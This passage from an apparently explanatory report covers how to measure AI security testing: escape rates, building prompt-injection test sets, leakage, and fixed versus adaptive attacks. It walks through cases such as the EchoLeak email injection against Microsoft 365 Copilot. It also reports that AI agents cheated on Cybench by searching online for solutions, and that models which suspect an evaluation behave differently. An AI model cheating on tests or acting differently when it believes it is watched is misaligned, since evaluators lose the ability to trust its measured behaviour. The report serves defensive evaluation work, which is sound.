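| Two missed flaws drop from critical to high | 1 | 18 | 5.6% |
| Two detected flaws drop from critical to high | 3 | 18 | 16.7% |
| Two missed flaws rise from high to critical | 5 | 22 | 22.7% |
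| Two detected flaws rise from high to critical | 3 | 22 | 13.6% |

The rate ranges from 5.6% to 22.7%, although the testers found the same flaws in every row. Someone who wants a low rate will be tempted to downgrade missed flaws and to call detected flaws critical too readily. The shop can guard against this by settling the severity of every flaw in the set before testing starts. For flaws found in the live assistant, it can ask two people to rate each one independently without telling them when it was found. If they disagree about whether a flaw is critical, the report should give the rate with and without it.

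### Which flaws count against the testing

O'Reilly distinguishes several reasons why a released product contains defects: testers may have found a defect that nobody repaired, testers may have missed it, or a developer may have introduced it while repairing something else. A team that wants to judge its testing needs rules for telling these cases apart, and it should write them before any defects surface.

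A flaw outside the agreed scope of the tests counts toward the field escape rate because it is still a flaw in the product. But it's unfair to blame testers for missing it if they were told not to test that component. The same applies to a flaw that entered the assistant after testing, for example with a new tool or a model update, unless a later round of tests covered the change. The shop can publish a second rate that excludes both kinds of flaw.

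Suppose that, of the 6 critical flaws from the first year, one was in a payment service outside the scope and another came with a tool the shop added in month five. Excluding these two, 4 of 22 critical flaws escaped, or 18%. The shop should publish this rate beside the 25% for the whole product. Otherwise, it could improve its figure by narrowing the scope of its tests.

It may be hard to establish when a flaw entered the system. A post on Microsoft's developer site warns that a team can't track defect removal efficiency unless it records when each defect was introduced, and that hardly anyone the author knew did this. To check whether the flaw was present during testing, the shop can keep a copy of the version it tested and try the new attack on it. This may not be possible if an outside company supplies the model and has since replaced it. Because the model's output is partly random, a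 single failed attempt is also weak evidence that the old version lacked the flaw. If the shop can't establish the date, it should count the flaw as an escape, so that missing records don't lower the escape rate.

If testers found a critical flaw and management accepted the risk and released the assistant anyway, the flaw counts as one of the 18 found before release, even if a customer later reports it. PPI, however, counts only defects that a company both found and repaired. By that standard, a single accepted flaw among the 18 would change the shop's first-year result from 6 in 24 (25%) to 7 in 24 (29%). Both figures are useful, but only the 25% measures detection. The shop should list its accepted risks separately so that a low escape rate does not hide them.

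Flaws that a company's own staff find after release are escapes too. PSM's *Continuous Iterative Development*, a guide to software measurement, separates escapes found in a company's internal operations from those found outside, and includes both in the total. The split is useful because a company that keeps testing after release will find more escapes than one that stops.

### A critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

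Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An attacker could send one email and get the assistant to leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

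exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the text of Microsoft's advisory. Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that customers do not need to take any action and that the flaw has not been exploited. The last statement can only cover attacks that Microsoft knows about, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accordingly describes it as no *known* exploitation against customers.

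Whether the flaw was critical depends on the rater. Its record in the GCVE (2025) database contains two CVSS 3.1 scores, a 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and a 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ on two of the eight metrics. Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and had a small effect on data integrity, while the National Vulnerability Database judged that it did neither. Accepting only Microsoft's first judgment would give a score of 8.6, and accepting only the second would give 8.2. Both scores are high, so the flaw is critical only if Microsoft is right on both points. The first point concerns Scope, the metric on which Wunder and colleagues found so little agreement. Under Microsoft's own table for AI systems, the flaw is clearly critical because it exposed another user's data without a click.

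If we accept Microsoft's rating, the case shows that a released AI product had a critical vulnerability, but it shows much less about Microsoft's testing. Outsiders can't tell from the advisory whether testers had tried this kind of attack, or whether they had found the flaw and someone had accepted the risk. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and the public record gives no version number for the affected software, so outsiders also can't tell whether the flaw was present when Microsoft last tested the product.

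Microsoft knew about this class of attack. Reddy and Gujral explain that Copilot already had a prompt injection filter, which the researchers' email evaded. But a company can install a filter without testing it thoroughly, and even thorough testing can miss an attack.

Microsoft's advisory also cannot be used to calculate an escape rate, because it does not give the number of critical flaws testers found before release. If this were the only critical flaw to surface after release, the rate would be 1% if Microsoft's testers had found 99 others beforehand, and 50% if they had found one.

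Counting advisories does not solve the problem, because the count depends on what companies choose to publish. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes Microsoft as explaining that cloud providers used to disclose flaws they had fixed only if customers had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would start publishing fixed flaws that require no customer action. A later increase in its advisories could therefore reflect the new policy rather than worse testing.

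An advisory does not show that an outsider found the flaw. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three critical flaws that Microsoft says it found through internal testing. Advisories can also appear months after a flaw is reported. A count of Copilot's published vulnerabilities at the end of May 2025 would have left out the one Aim Security had reported in January.

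More flaws in the same product have since appeared. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 that also scored 9.3, and Microsoft has published further Copilot flaws that could expose information, including *CVE-2026-26129* and *CVE-2026-42824*. This could mean that the testing is poor, the product keeps changing or more researchers are examining it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when each flaw entered the product, how much effort went into finding it and how many others Microsoft's testers caught before release.

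## Choosing and building the test set

The shop's seeded escape rate of 15% depends on which 20 critical flaws its security team put into the test copy. With 20 different flaws, the same testers might have missed none, or half. The attack success rate also depends on which cases the testers send. A team can't avoid this, but it can choose flaws and cases by a written procedure before it knows any results, so that readers can judge what the figures cover.

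Besides the known-flaw set, the shop needs a test set of attacks and harmless messages for testers to send. The assistant should handle the harmless messages normally.

### The threat model and the grid

A threat model is a written description of who might attack a system, what they could reach and what they would gain. OWASP advises writing it before testing starts and including every tool, data source and outside input. The shop names three kinds of attacker: strangers who can send an email, customers with an account, and suppliers who can edit help pages. It leaves out its own staff and records that decision, because the test results would not show the omission.

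The team then crosses the attackers' goals with their entry points. The shop's two security rules give two goals, which are obtaining another customer's data and obtaining a refund against policy. An attacker's text can reach the assistant through the body of an email, an attachment, a help page or the note field on an order. That makes eight cells. The team sets a quota of 30 attack cases for each, 240 in all, and only then looks at what it already has. Its archive (invented, like the rest of the shop) contains 219 cases:

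| Entry point | Another customer's data | Refund against policy |
|---|---|---|
| Email text | 96 | 71 |
| Attachment | 22 | 14 |
| Help page | 3 | 0 |
| Order note | 9 | 4 |

About three quarters of these cases use the body of an email. A success rate based on all 219 would mostly reflect that one route, and readers would not learn that nobody had tried to get a refund through a help page. To meet its quotas, the team sets aside 107 surplus email cases and has to find 128 cases for the other routes.

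*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, a study of flaws in ordinary program code, also used equal quotas. Its researchers aimed for exactly 50 verified samples in each of 25 classes of weakness, and generated realistic ones where they had too few real ones. They argue that rare weaknesses, such as passwords written directly into source code, can still be very dangerous. But attackers do not spread their efforts evenly over a grid, so an average over the shop's 240 cases does not predict how often real attacks will succeed. The shop should also report a rate for each cell and list any cells it can't fill, since OWASP treats a gap in coverage as a finding in its own right.

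OWASP also suggests removing attacks whose success the company would accept, but keeping them on file in case its attitude to risk changes. The shop should do this before testing, because afterwards it would be tempting to decide that the successful attacks had been acceptable.

### Five sources of cases

| Source | What it represents | What it leaves out | Is the truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|
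| Public benchmarks | Attacks that researchers have published | The shop's own tools, documents and rules | The goal is known, but not whether the shop's system has the flaw |
| Past findings | Real flaws in this system | Flaws that nobody has found | Yes, if the team can reproduce the flaw |
| Planted flaws | Weaknesses that the team can imagine and build | Weaknesses that nobody thought of | Yes, once the team has shown that an attack can exploit the flaw |
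| Machine-generated attacks | Variations that a program can produce in bulk | Ideas far from its starting examples | Only for confirmed successes |
| Competitions and bounties | Whatever motivated outsiders try | Targets that the rules exclude or the prizes neglect | Only for confirmed submissions |

Only past findings and planted flaws provide a list of vulnerabilities that are certainly present, which the detection and escape rates need as their denominator. The other sources supply attacks, and if one works, the team can add the flaw behind it to the next known-flaw set.

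Public benchmarks are cheap and allow comparisons between systems. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of prompt injection against assistants with tools, has 629 security test cases and 70 tools, but it does not include the shop's refund tool. These counts come from Kili Technology, which sells private test data and so has an interest in finding fault with public benchmarks.

Scores on a public set can also fall too low to distinguish between strong models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an attack success rate on AgentDojo of 11.9% for Muse Spark 1.0 and 0.7% for version 1.1. Meta also tested version 1.1 on private benchmarks and with outside testers, and reports a large overall improvement in resistance to prompt injection. Familiarity with AgentDojo therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but a team that saw only the AgentDojo score could not tell. These tests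 covered the model without any surrounding defences.

The shop's past findings fit its system exactly, but they make its testers look better at detecting flaws than they are, because this team's methods found most of them and will probably find them again. The testers also missed four critical flaws that were in scope and present in the live assistant at the time, and these are more useful. To include an old flaw, the team has to restore the old version or undo the repair, then check that the attack works again.

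If a vulnerability is public, an LLM that carries out the attacks may have memorised a description of it, such as a published audit, and can report the flaw without having discovered it. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, raised this problem with EVMBench, a set of 120 vulnerabilities in programs that run on blockchains.

Machine-generated attacks are the quickest way to fill empty cells, and they can expose weaknesses that a fixed list misses. ControlPlane's *Out on the GenAI Wild West* tested DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, with 381 single-message attacks, of which 10.2% succeeded. A second run repeated those attacks and added 371 conversations in which an LLM played a persistent attacker, and the overall success rate rose to 32.0%. If the single-message attacks did no better the second time, about 54% of the conversations must have succeeded. The rate for OpenAI's o3-mini stayed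 roughly the same, so the benefit depends on the model.

Human testers bring languages and ideas that a program's starting examples may lack. Kili Technology reports that OpenAI's work on GPT-4o involved more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages. But the organisers of a competition or bounty mostly hear about successes, because testers who fail have little reason to send in a report. A low number of submissions can therefore mean either strong defences or a small prize.

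Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the first version of the model, includes a review by a hired outside team. The team found a handful of valid jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its product before launch. Testers can reuse the jailbreaks to check whether the fixes hold, but those cases are no longer a fair sample of what a new attacker might try.

### How to plant a flaw

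Suppose the shop's refund tool normally checks that an order belongs to the person who wrote the email. To plant a flaw, the team removes that check in the test copy. The team then sends a refund request for someone else's order to both versions of the tool, without involving the model. The original must reject the request, and the altered version must accept it.

OWASP recommends testing tool permissions directly in this way, and warns that a control written only in the system prompt does not protect against injection. If the shop's only protection was a sentence telling the assistant to check who owns the order, deleting it would not plant a new flaw, because the tool itself never checked ownership.

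Someone outside the testing group must also use an email to get the assistant to make the forbidden call at least once. Otherwise, the set might contain a flaw that nobody can reach through the assistant, and failing to find it would raise the escape rate.

To create a flaw in document retrieval, the team puts a fictitious customer's address in an internal complaints file and gives the file the wrong access setting, so that the assistant can retrieve it for anyone. OWASP advises loading test documents through the same process as real ones, and confirming that a search returns them before testing what the model does. If the team skips that check and no address leaks, it can't tell whether the model withheld the address or never received it.

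OWASP counts a search that returns an unauthorised passage as a failure even if the model does not use it. The shop therefore has to decide in advance whether testers must extract the address or only show that the search returned it. The address should be unique so that a simple text search can detect it in a reply. When testing ends, the team deletes the file and checks that no copies remain in the search index or any cache.

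With 100 flaws in one copy, an attack may succeed through any of several. Giving each planted flaw its own switch helps the team identify which one the attack used. When an attack works, the team turns off the suspected flaw and repeats the attack. If the attack then fails consistently over many attempts, the testers get credit for that flaw. Without a switch, two flaws in the refund tool could be almost impossible to tell apart.

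Planted flaws may well be easier to find than natural ones. The people who plant them tend to think of the same weaknesses as the people who look for them, especially if they work together. A planted flaw is usually one deliberate change in one place, whereas a natural one can arise from several components that each work as intended. The requirement to demonstrate an attack also excludes flaws that can be exploited in only one attempt in a thousand. And testers who know that a copy contains flaws will keep looking after finding nothing, when they might otherwise have stopped.

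Planted flaws could also be harder to find than real ones, since a determined colleague can hide a flaw very well. The shop can check by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind. Suppose 60 of its 100 known flaws are planted and 40 are reproductions of real ones, and the testers found 48 of the planted flaws (80%) and 22 of the reproductions (55%). The overall detection rate is still 70%, but it would rise if the team planted more flaws and reproduced fewer. For flaws that occur naturally, 55% is the better guide, and even that may be too high, because somebody had already found each of the flaws that the team reproduced.

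### Harmless cases and near-duplicates

If a test set contains only attacks, a system can get a perfect score by refusing everything. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces Deception Benchmark, which tests whether a model that reviews source code can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. The benchmark doesn't test attacks on LLM applications, but one of its results is an extreme example of the same problem. With a plain prompt, Mistral Large flagged all the vulnerable samples and 99% of the safe ones, so it would have scored 100% if the set had contained no safe samples.

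Harmless cases are just as necessary for judging a defence, because attack results alone don't show whether it also blocks legitimate questions. Meta compared the first Muse Spark model with its Meta AI product, which adds further protections. The success rate of attacks seeking help with cybercrime fell slightly, from 9.0% to 8.2%. But refusals of legitimate questions about cybersecurity rose from 11.0% to 17.6% in the product's slower "Thinking" mode, and to 30.3% in its "Instant" mode.

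The shop should match its harmless cases to its attacks. If every attack arrives as an attachment and no harmless message does, a filter can score perfectly by blocking attachments. Each cell in the grid needs harmless messages that use the same entry point as its attacks, including some that share vocabulary with attacks, such as a customer forwarding a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it.

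The next step is to find near-duplicates. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, expands 110 base tasks to 440, according to Kili Technology. The 440 tasks are useful for testing whether a change of wording matters, but they are not 440 independent ideas. If the shop fills a cell with ten attacks in three wordings each, the cell contains ten families of cases, far short of its quota of 30.

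Text-similarity software can suggest which cases belong together, but a person has to decide, because two emails that differ by one word may exploit different tools, and two with no words in common may exploit the same missing check. The team can keep variations of a case, since OWASP recommends them for testing filters, but should give them a shared family label and count each family once.

### Labels that reviewers dispute

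Each case then needs a label that records whether it is an attack or harmless and, for an attack, its goal, entry point and condition for success. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, such as a customer's email asking the assistant to disregard an earlier message.

AWS had several reviewers examine each label in Deception Benchmark without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. When they disagreed, a further review compared the original reasoning with the objection, and people handled whatever remained unresolved. AWS moved disputed samples to an unscored pool instead of changing their labels, and repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. Of the 14,822 samples, 9,695 count toward the score.

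This rule prevents an argument between reviewers from turning a correct label into a wrong one, but it doesn't catch a label that was wrong from the start and that every reviewer accepted. AWS also had people check 100 randomly chosen scored samples, and they found no errors. However, a set with 3% of its labels wrong, or about 290 of the 9,695 samples, would still pass such a check about one time in twenty.

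Removing disputed cases may also make a test set easier. Reviewers tend to disagree about subtle cases, which detectors often get wrong. Suppose the shop has 400 labelled messages and removes 40 because reviewers disagreed about them. Its filter classifies 324 of the remaining 360 correctly, which is 90%. If it classified only 24 of the 40 disputed messages correctly, its accuracy on the full set would be 87%.

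AWS discarded samples that leading models solved easily, which has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect is larger. The shop can at least state how many cases it removed and calculate the filter's lowest and highest possible accuracy. The filter's accuracy would be 81% if it got all 40 disputed cases wrong and 91% if it got them all right.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the people or models whose work the cases are supposed to measure. If the shop adjusts its filter until it catches 50 particular emails, its success on those emails does not show how the filter will handle new ones. The same applies to responses the team used to tune its evaluator.

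The usual protection is to split the cases into three parts. The team develops its defences on the first and tunes its evaluator on the second. It keeps the third, the held-out set, hidden from the people and models that build the system, its defences and its tests.

The split has to keep each family in one set. If a family has three wordings and the team assigns each to the development or held-out set by coin toss, there is a three in four chance that the family will end up in both. The filter's held-out score would then partly reflect attacks that its developers had already seen in slightly different words.

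Repeatedly using a held-out set to choose between filters also inflates the winner's score. Suppose the team tests 20 versions of its filter on 100 held-out attacks and keeps the one that scores best. If every version has a true detection rate of 60% and they make their errors independently, the winner will still score about 69% on average because of luck. Similar versions make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the team should still confirm the winner's score on cases it didn't use to make the choice.

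AWS publishes the samples in its benchmark but withholds the labels, and mixes unscored samples in with the scored ones. People submit their predictions and receive a score. This makes it harder to tune a tool to the answers, although anyone who submits often enough can still learn from the scores. The shop can do the same on a small scale by having one person run the held-out set and give the developers only the totals.

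The shop can't control whether a model may have been trained on public attack collections and discussions of them. ControlPlane calls it "dataset rot" when models have learned to resist the known attacks in a fixed set. The shop can't inspect a supplier's training data, so it should write its held-out cases itself and never publish them.

Cases can also leak during the test. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, found that AI agents had searched the internet for solutions to a set of hacking challenges called Cybench. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs. That is too little to affect most scores, but the true rate may be higher, and an agent could cheat far more often if the answers were easier to reach. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to check agents' logs for cheating. The shop should also keep the list of planted flaws on a machine that its attack software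 can't reach.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a case that a model has never seen can look like a test. For the first Muse Spark report, Meta had another LLM read the model's written reasoning and mark any sign, however vague, that the model suspected an evaluation. The report's summary gives the share of samples with such signs as 19.8% for public benchmarks and 2.0% for internal ones, while its detailed section gives averages of 17.6% and 1.0%. These benchmarks tested honesty, instruction-following and similar behaviour, not security.

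The size of the gap depends on the averaging method. Meta's detailed results cover six public tests and three internal ones, and in the averages, a test with 100 samples counts as much as one with 9,131. Pooling the samples gives 9.9% for the public tests and 1.2% for the internal ones, still an eightfold difference. Two versions of one public test, DeceptionBench, had rates of about 36%, while the other four public tests ranged from 7% to 12%.

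Meta suggests that the model may have picked up public discussion of these benchmarks in training, or that the internal scenarios were more realistic. The tests also differ in subject. DeceptionBench checks whether a model will lie, which makes its scenarios rather theatrical, while the internal tests concern flattery and unclear requests, which come up in ordinary conversations. The rate never exceeded 2.1% in Meta's separate tests of chemistry and biology knowledge, which included public benchmarks, so being public is not enough to make a benchmark look like a test to the model.

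Suspicion matters for measurement only if the model behaves differently when it is suspicious. On three of the tests, Muse Spark scored better when it voiced suspicion. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that a model should decline to answer, it correctly declined 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% of the time when it did not. Meta does not claim that suspicion caused the difference. An obviously unanswerable question might both look like a test and be easier to decline. The figures also exclude any suspicion the model did not write down.

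If a similar effect occurs in security testing, a model will resist staged attacks better than real ones, and the measured attack success rate will be too low. The shop can reduce the risk by giving its fictitious customers ordinary names, plausible addresses and a few routine past orders. It can also take some attacks from a public benchmark, rewrite them as emails about its own products, and run both versions. If the rewritten attacks succeed much more often, the benchmark's original wording probably makes the assistant look safer than it is.

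### Freezing and renewing the set

The team freezes the test set before the first scored run. It gives the set a version number and records the date, the number of cases in each cell and the condition for success in each case. It also stores a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, so that nobody can remove an inconvenient case unnoticed after seeing the results.

People will still find mistakes in the labels. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a University of Washington paper about testing AI fact-checkers, argues that reference labels should come from a continuing process instead of a fixed dataset. The shop can do this and still freeze its test set if it puts each correction into a new version. It can then rescore its stored responses against the new labels, so that a corrected label does not look like a change in the assistant.

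A frozen set gradually goes out of date. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and reviewing the choice of attacks as techniques and the system's circumstances change. The shop might replace a quarter of its held-out cases every three months and move the old ones to the development set, where they can still help improve the filter. If the assistant gains a new tool or a new source of documents, the grid needs new cells immediately.

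Each time the team replaces cases, it should run the old and new sets on the same version of the assistant. If attacks succeed in 12% of attempts with the old set and 18% with the new one, the new attacks are more effective and the assistant's security hasn't changed. The shop should then compare next quarter's result with the 18%.

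## Why the escape rate changes with the test cases

Suppose the shop's security team replaces its 20 critical flaws with a set of 100. An attacker can exploit 80 of them with a direct jailbreak and the other 20 only by injection through a document. The testers miss 4 of the jailbreak flaws (5%) and 8 of the document flaws (40%), so the seeded escape rate is 12%.

If the set had contained 20 jailbreak flaws and 80 document flaws, the same testers, missing the same share of each kind, would have missed 1 and 32. The escape rate would have been 33%, with the same assistant and the same testers. (The shop's figures are still invented.)

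### A weighted average

Let N be the number of critical flaws in the set, n_k the number in class k, and m_k the number in that class that the testers miss. The overall escape rate is then

E = Σ m_k / N = Σ (n_k / N) × (m_k / n_k) = Σ w_k × e_k,

where w_k is the class's share of the set and e_k is the escape rate within the class. For the shop's first set, E = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

| Jailbreak flaws | Document flaws | Missed | Escape rate |
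|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 4 + 8 | 12% |
| 60 | 40 | 3 + 16 | 19% |
| 40 | 60 | 2 + 24 | 26% |
| 20 | 80 | 1 + 32 | 33% |

Replacing ten jailbreak flaws with ten document flaws raises the overall escape rate by 3.5 percentage points, because the escape rates for the two classes are 35 points apart. The team could get any overall rate between 5% and 40% by choosing the mix of flaws. If the testers missed the same share of both classes, the mix would not affect the overall rate.

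A change in the mix of flaws can also make better testing look worse. Suppose the testers improve, and a year later miss none of the jailbreak flaws and only 30% of the document flaws. If the new set has 20 jailbreak flaws and 80 document flaws, they miss 24 of 100. The escape rate has risen from 12% to 24% even though it fell in both classes.

The formula also applies to attack success rates, and a similar pattern appears in Jannawar's (2026) University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. Jannawar built several versions of a test application and attacked them with a fixed library of 279 prompts. One version had extra instructions against injection in its system prompt. Another had the same instructions and could also retrieve documents. Jannawar reports a "detection rate", defined as the share of prompts that succeeded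 or possibly succeeded, of 13.6% for the version without retrieval and 20.1% for the version with it.

On the 167 prompts with results for both versions, 32 succeeded against the hardened version (19.2%) and 21 against the retrieval version (12.6%), which reverses the order of the totals. The retrieval version has the higher total because it was also tested with 82 prompts that attack document retrieval, 33 of which succeeded. Those prompts do not apply to the hardened version. Another 30 prompts have no result for the retrieval version.

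Retrieval gave attackers another way in, so the higher total has some meaning, but it can't show which version better resists the same attacks. The figures also need some caution because the thesis labels its table of overall rates "expected", and the outcomes it lists for the retrieval version add up to only 99 prompts.

### Reporting by class and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to publish, for each class, the number of flaws and the number missed. Readers can then calculate the overall rate for any mix of classes.

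If the shop wants a single figure that it can track from year to year, it needs a threat profile, a written statement of how much weight each class should have. Suppose it gives jailbreaks a weight of 40% and documents 60%. It multiplies each class rate by that weight and adds the results:

| | Jailbreak flaws missed | Document flaws missed | Rate in the set | Rate under the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
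| First year | 5% | 40% | 12% | 26% |
| Second year | 0% | 30% | 24% | 18% |

The reweighted rate falls from 26% to 18%, which correctly reflects the better testing.

Reweighting can't correct for a class of flaw that is missing from the test set. Suppose the profile also gives 10% of the weight to injection through order notes, and the set contains no such flaws. If the escape rate for the other classes is 18%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 16.2%, if testing would catch every order-note flaw, to 26.2%, if it would miss them all. If the team leaves the class out and reports 18%, it assumes that testing would miss order-note flaws at the same rate as the others. A very small class causes a similar problem. With only two flaws, its measured escape rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a large weight magnifies the effect of chance on the overall rate.

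### The Llama Scout study

A breakdown is useful only if readers can tell how its parts relate to the total. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how the security firm Dreadnode tested Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The test covered 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. An AI agent ran three attack methods, each of which revised its prompts over several trials, and combined them with ways of disguising the request. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, and reported an 85% success rate.

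The rate depended on how the agent disguised the request. It was 75% when the agent encoded the request, 80% with no disguise, and 100% with two techniques in which the agent asked the model to play a role or adopt a persona. If the agent had used only encoding, the overall rate would presumably have been about ten points lower for the same model.

The attack methods had success rates of 96%, 100% and 100%, but the overall rate was 85%. An average can't be lower than every rate it combines, so the overall rate must have a different denominator. Perhaps each method's rate was the share of goals it achieved at least once, while the overall rate was the share of all attacks that succeeded.

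The 85% also seems to include some very weak results. Dheekonda and colleagues list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, which is a success rate of only 62.5% even with the partial ones included. They also report 573 "findings", which is 85% of the 674 attacks. That is 152 more than the 421 full and partial jailbreaks, and they rate 152 findings as low severity. They therefore appear to have counted the same 152 attacks as refusals in the list and as successes in the headline.

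Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* cautions that a result on a mid-size 2025 model is weak evidence about the leading current systems. It also reports Dheekonda's observation that the agent sometimes refused to write attacks because its underlying model classified the objective as harmful. If the attack software will not test a class, that class has zero weight in the escape rate, even though nobody chose to exclude it. Dreadnode was still running its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on child safety.

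### Why no weighting is neutral

When classes are weighted equally, the escape rate depends on how the team divides the test cases into classes. With one class for jailbreaks and one for documents, the shop's original testers have an escape rate of 22.5%. If the team splits documents into attachments and help pages, and the testers miss 40% of each, the escape rate across the three equally weighted classes is 28.3%.

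Weights based on past incidents have a different bias, because they reflect only the attacks that people noticed, against the defences of the time. Weights based on potential harm suit an organization that cares most about its largest losses, but they require estimates of those losses.

The weights can also determine which testers look better. Suppose an outside firm misses 15% of jailbreak flaws and 25% of document flaws, while the shop's own testers miss 5% and 40%. The outside firm has the lower overall rate only if document flaws have more than 40% of the weight, so anyone who sets the weights after seeing these results is also deciding which testers rank higher.

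Attackers also choose their own mix of attacks. If they discover that document flaws survive testing more often, they can send only documents, and the relevant escape rate is then the shop's 40% for documents, regardless of the profile. They probably won't all switch, because they can't see the shop's rates for each class and they also consider effort and reward. But a profile that was accurate in January may be wrong by June, especially if the shop has closed the route attackers were using.

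The shop should therefore report the highest escape rate of any class beside the weighted rate. If there are many small classes, the highest rate will be partly due to chance. The 40% is the share of document flaws that testing misses, not the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw.

### Easy and hard flaws in the same class

Some flaws are much harder to find than others of the same class. Suppose a plain instruction exposes half of the 80 document flaws, and only an attack revised many times exposes the other half. The testers miss 4 of the 40 easy flaws (10%) and 28 of the 40 hard ones (70%), which gives the class rate of 40%. With 60 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, they would miss 6 and 14 at the same rates, and the class rate would be 25%.

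Reweighting by class does not correct for this, because all 80 flaws are in the same class either way. The team has to record difficulty separately, for example as the number of attempts a standard attack program needs to exploit each flaw. It should do so before the testers start. If it labeled flaws hard because the testers missed them, the escape rate for hard flaws would be 100% by definition.

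Difficulty also depends on how the testers attack. If they use only a stored list of prompts that exposes 36 of the 40 easy document flaws and none of the 40 hard ones, they miss 44 of 80, or 55%. Adding an adaptive search exposes 12 of the hard flaws as well, which lowers the escape rate to 40% and raises the attack success rate, although the assistant has the same flaws. If the set had contained only easy flaws, the stored list would have missed just 10%, and the shop would have had no sign that it needed stronger attacks.

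### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Jannawar also tested whether evolving attacks could find vulnerabilities that the fixed library missed. A program began with stored jailbreak prompts and scored the application's response to each. It kept the best prompts and had an LLM rewrite them for the next round. According to the abstract, the attacks succeeded within three to five rounds against targets that had resisted the full library.

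The results tables do not establish this. Some attacks from the fixed library worked against all three versions the tables cover, with 34 successes and 4 possible ones against the hardened version. Each version had only one evolutionary run. The program also counted an attack as successful when an automatic score reached 0.85, and 35% of that score came from avoiding refusal phrases and giving a long response. The thesis illustrates how evolving attacks work, but it is weak evidence of how many more vulnerabilities they find.

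Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Their methods could adapt to each defence: mathematical optimisation, a trained attack model, an LLM-guided search, and a competition with more than 500 people. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

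The stored attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of assistants with tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change how the prompt presents outside text. The search raised the attack success rate above 95% against both. Against another defence, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a detector, held up somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

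Nasr and colleagues tested each defence using the setup from its original paper, so they warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between defences. They also gave the attackers large computing budgets, so their results show that these defences can fail badly, but not how often they fail against an ordinary attacker.

Later work also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the increase varies widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful attack on each defence and averaged the success rates. The average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, but by only 11.5 points on another. PIGuard, MELON and the injection-resistant model were among the best defences against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks on these three succeeded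 at most 50% of the time, well below the rates Nasr and colleagues found. The underlying models and attacks differed, so adaptive tests are not all equally difficult.

*BrowseSafe++* compared fixed and adapted attacks on the same 1,024 web tasks. Depending on the agent, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks and the adapted ones on 30.7% to 95.4%. Adaptation allowed up to 64 attempts per task, so some of the increase may come from repetition alone. Success rates also varied with the attack's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 40.6% of tasks where the goal was only to change the answer, and on 7.9% of those where it was to change the application itself.

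The effect of a stronger attacker is clearest in Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. These Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attack succeeds if the target model calls a particular tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each scenario in teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. The table shows how often they succeeded within 150 queries:

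| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% |

A team that had only the weaker attacker would have reported a success rate of 0% for Gemini 4 Argon. With the stronger attacker and the full budget of 320 queries, the rate was 34%. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the models, so these rates do not describe Google's products. Most of the goals were harmless in themselves, and a model might be more resistant to a request to steal data.

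The attacker also succeeded far more often when it could learn between scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios when it used a fixed list of strategies, and in 95% when it started with an empty list and added whatever worked. Because an attacker that learns is better prepared for later scenarios than for earlier ones, the number and order of test cases can also affect the rate.

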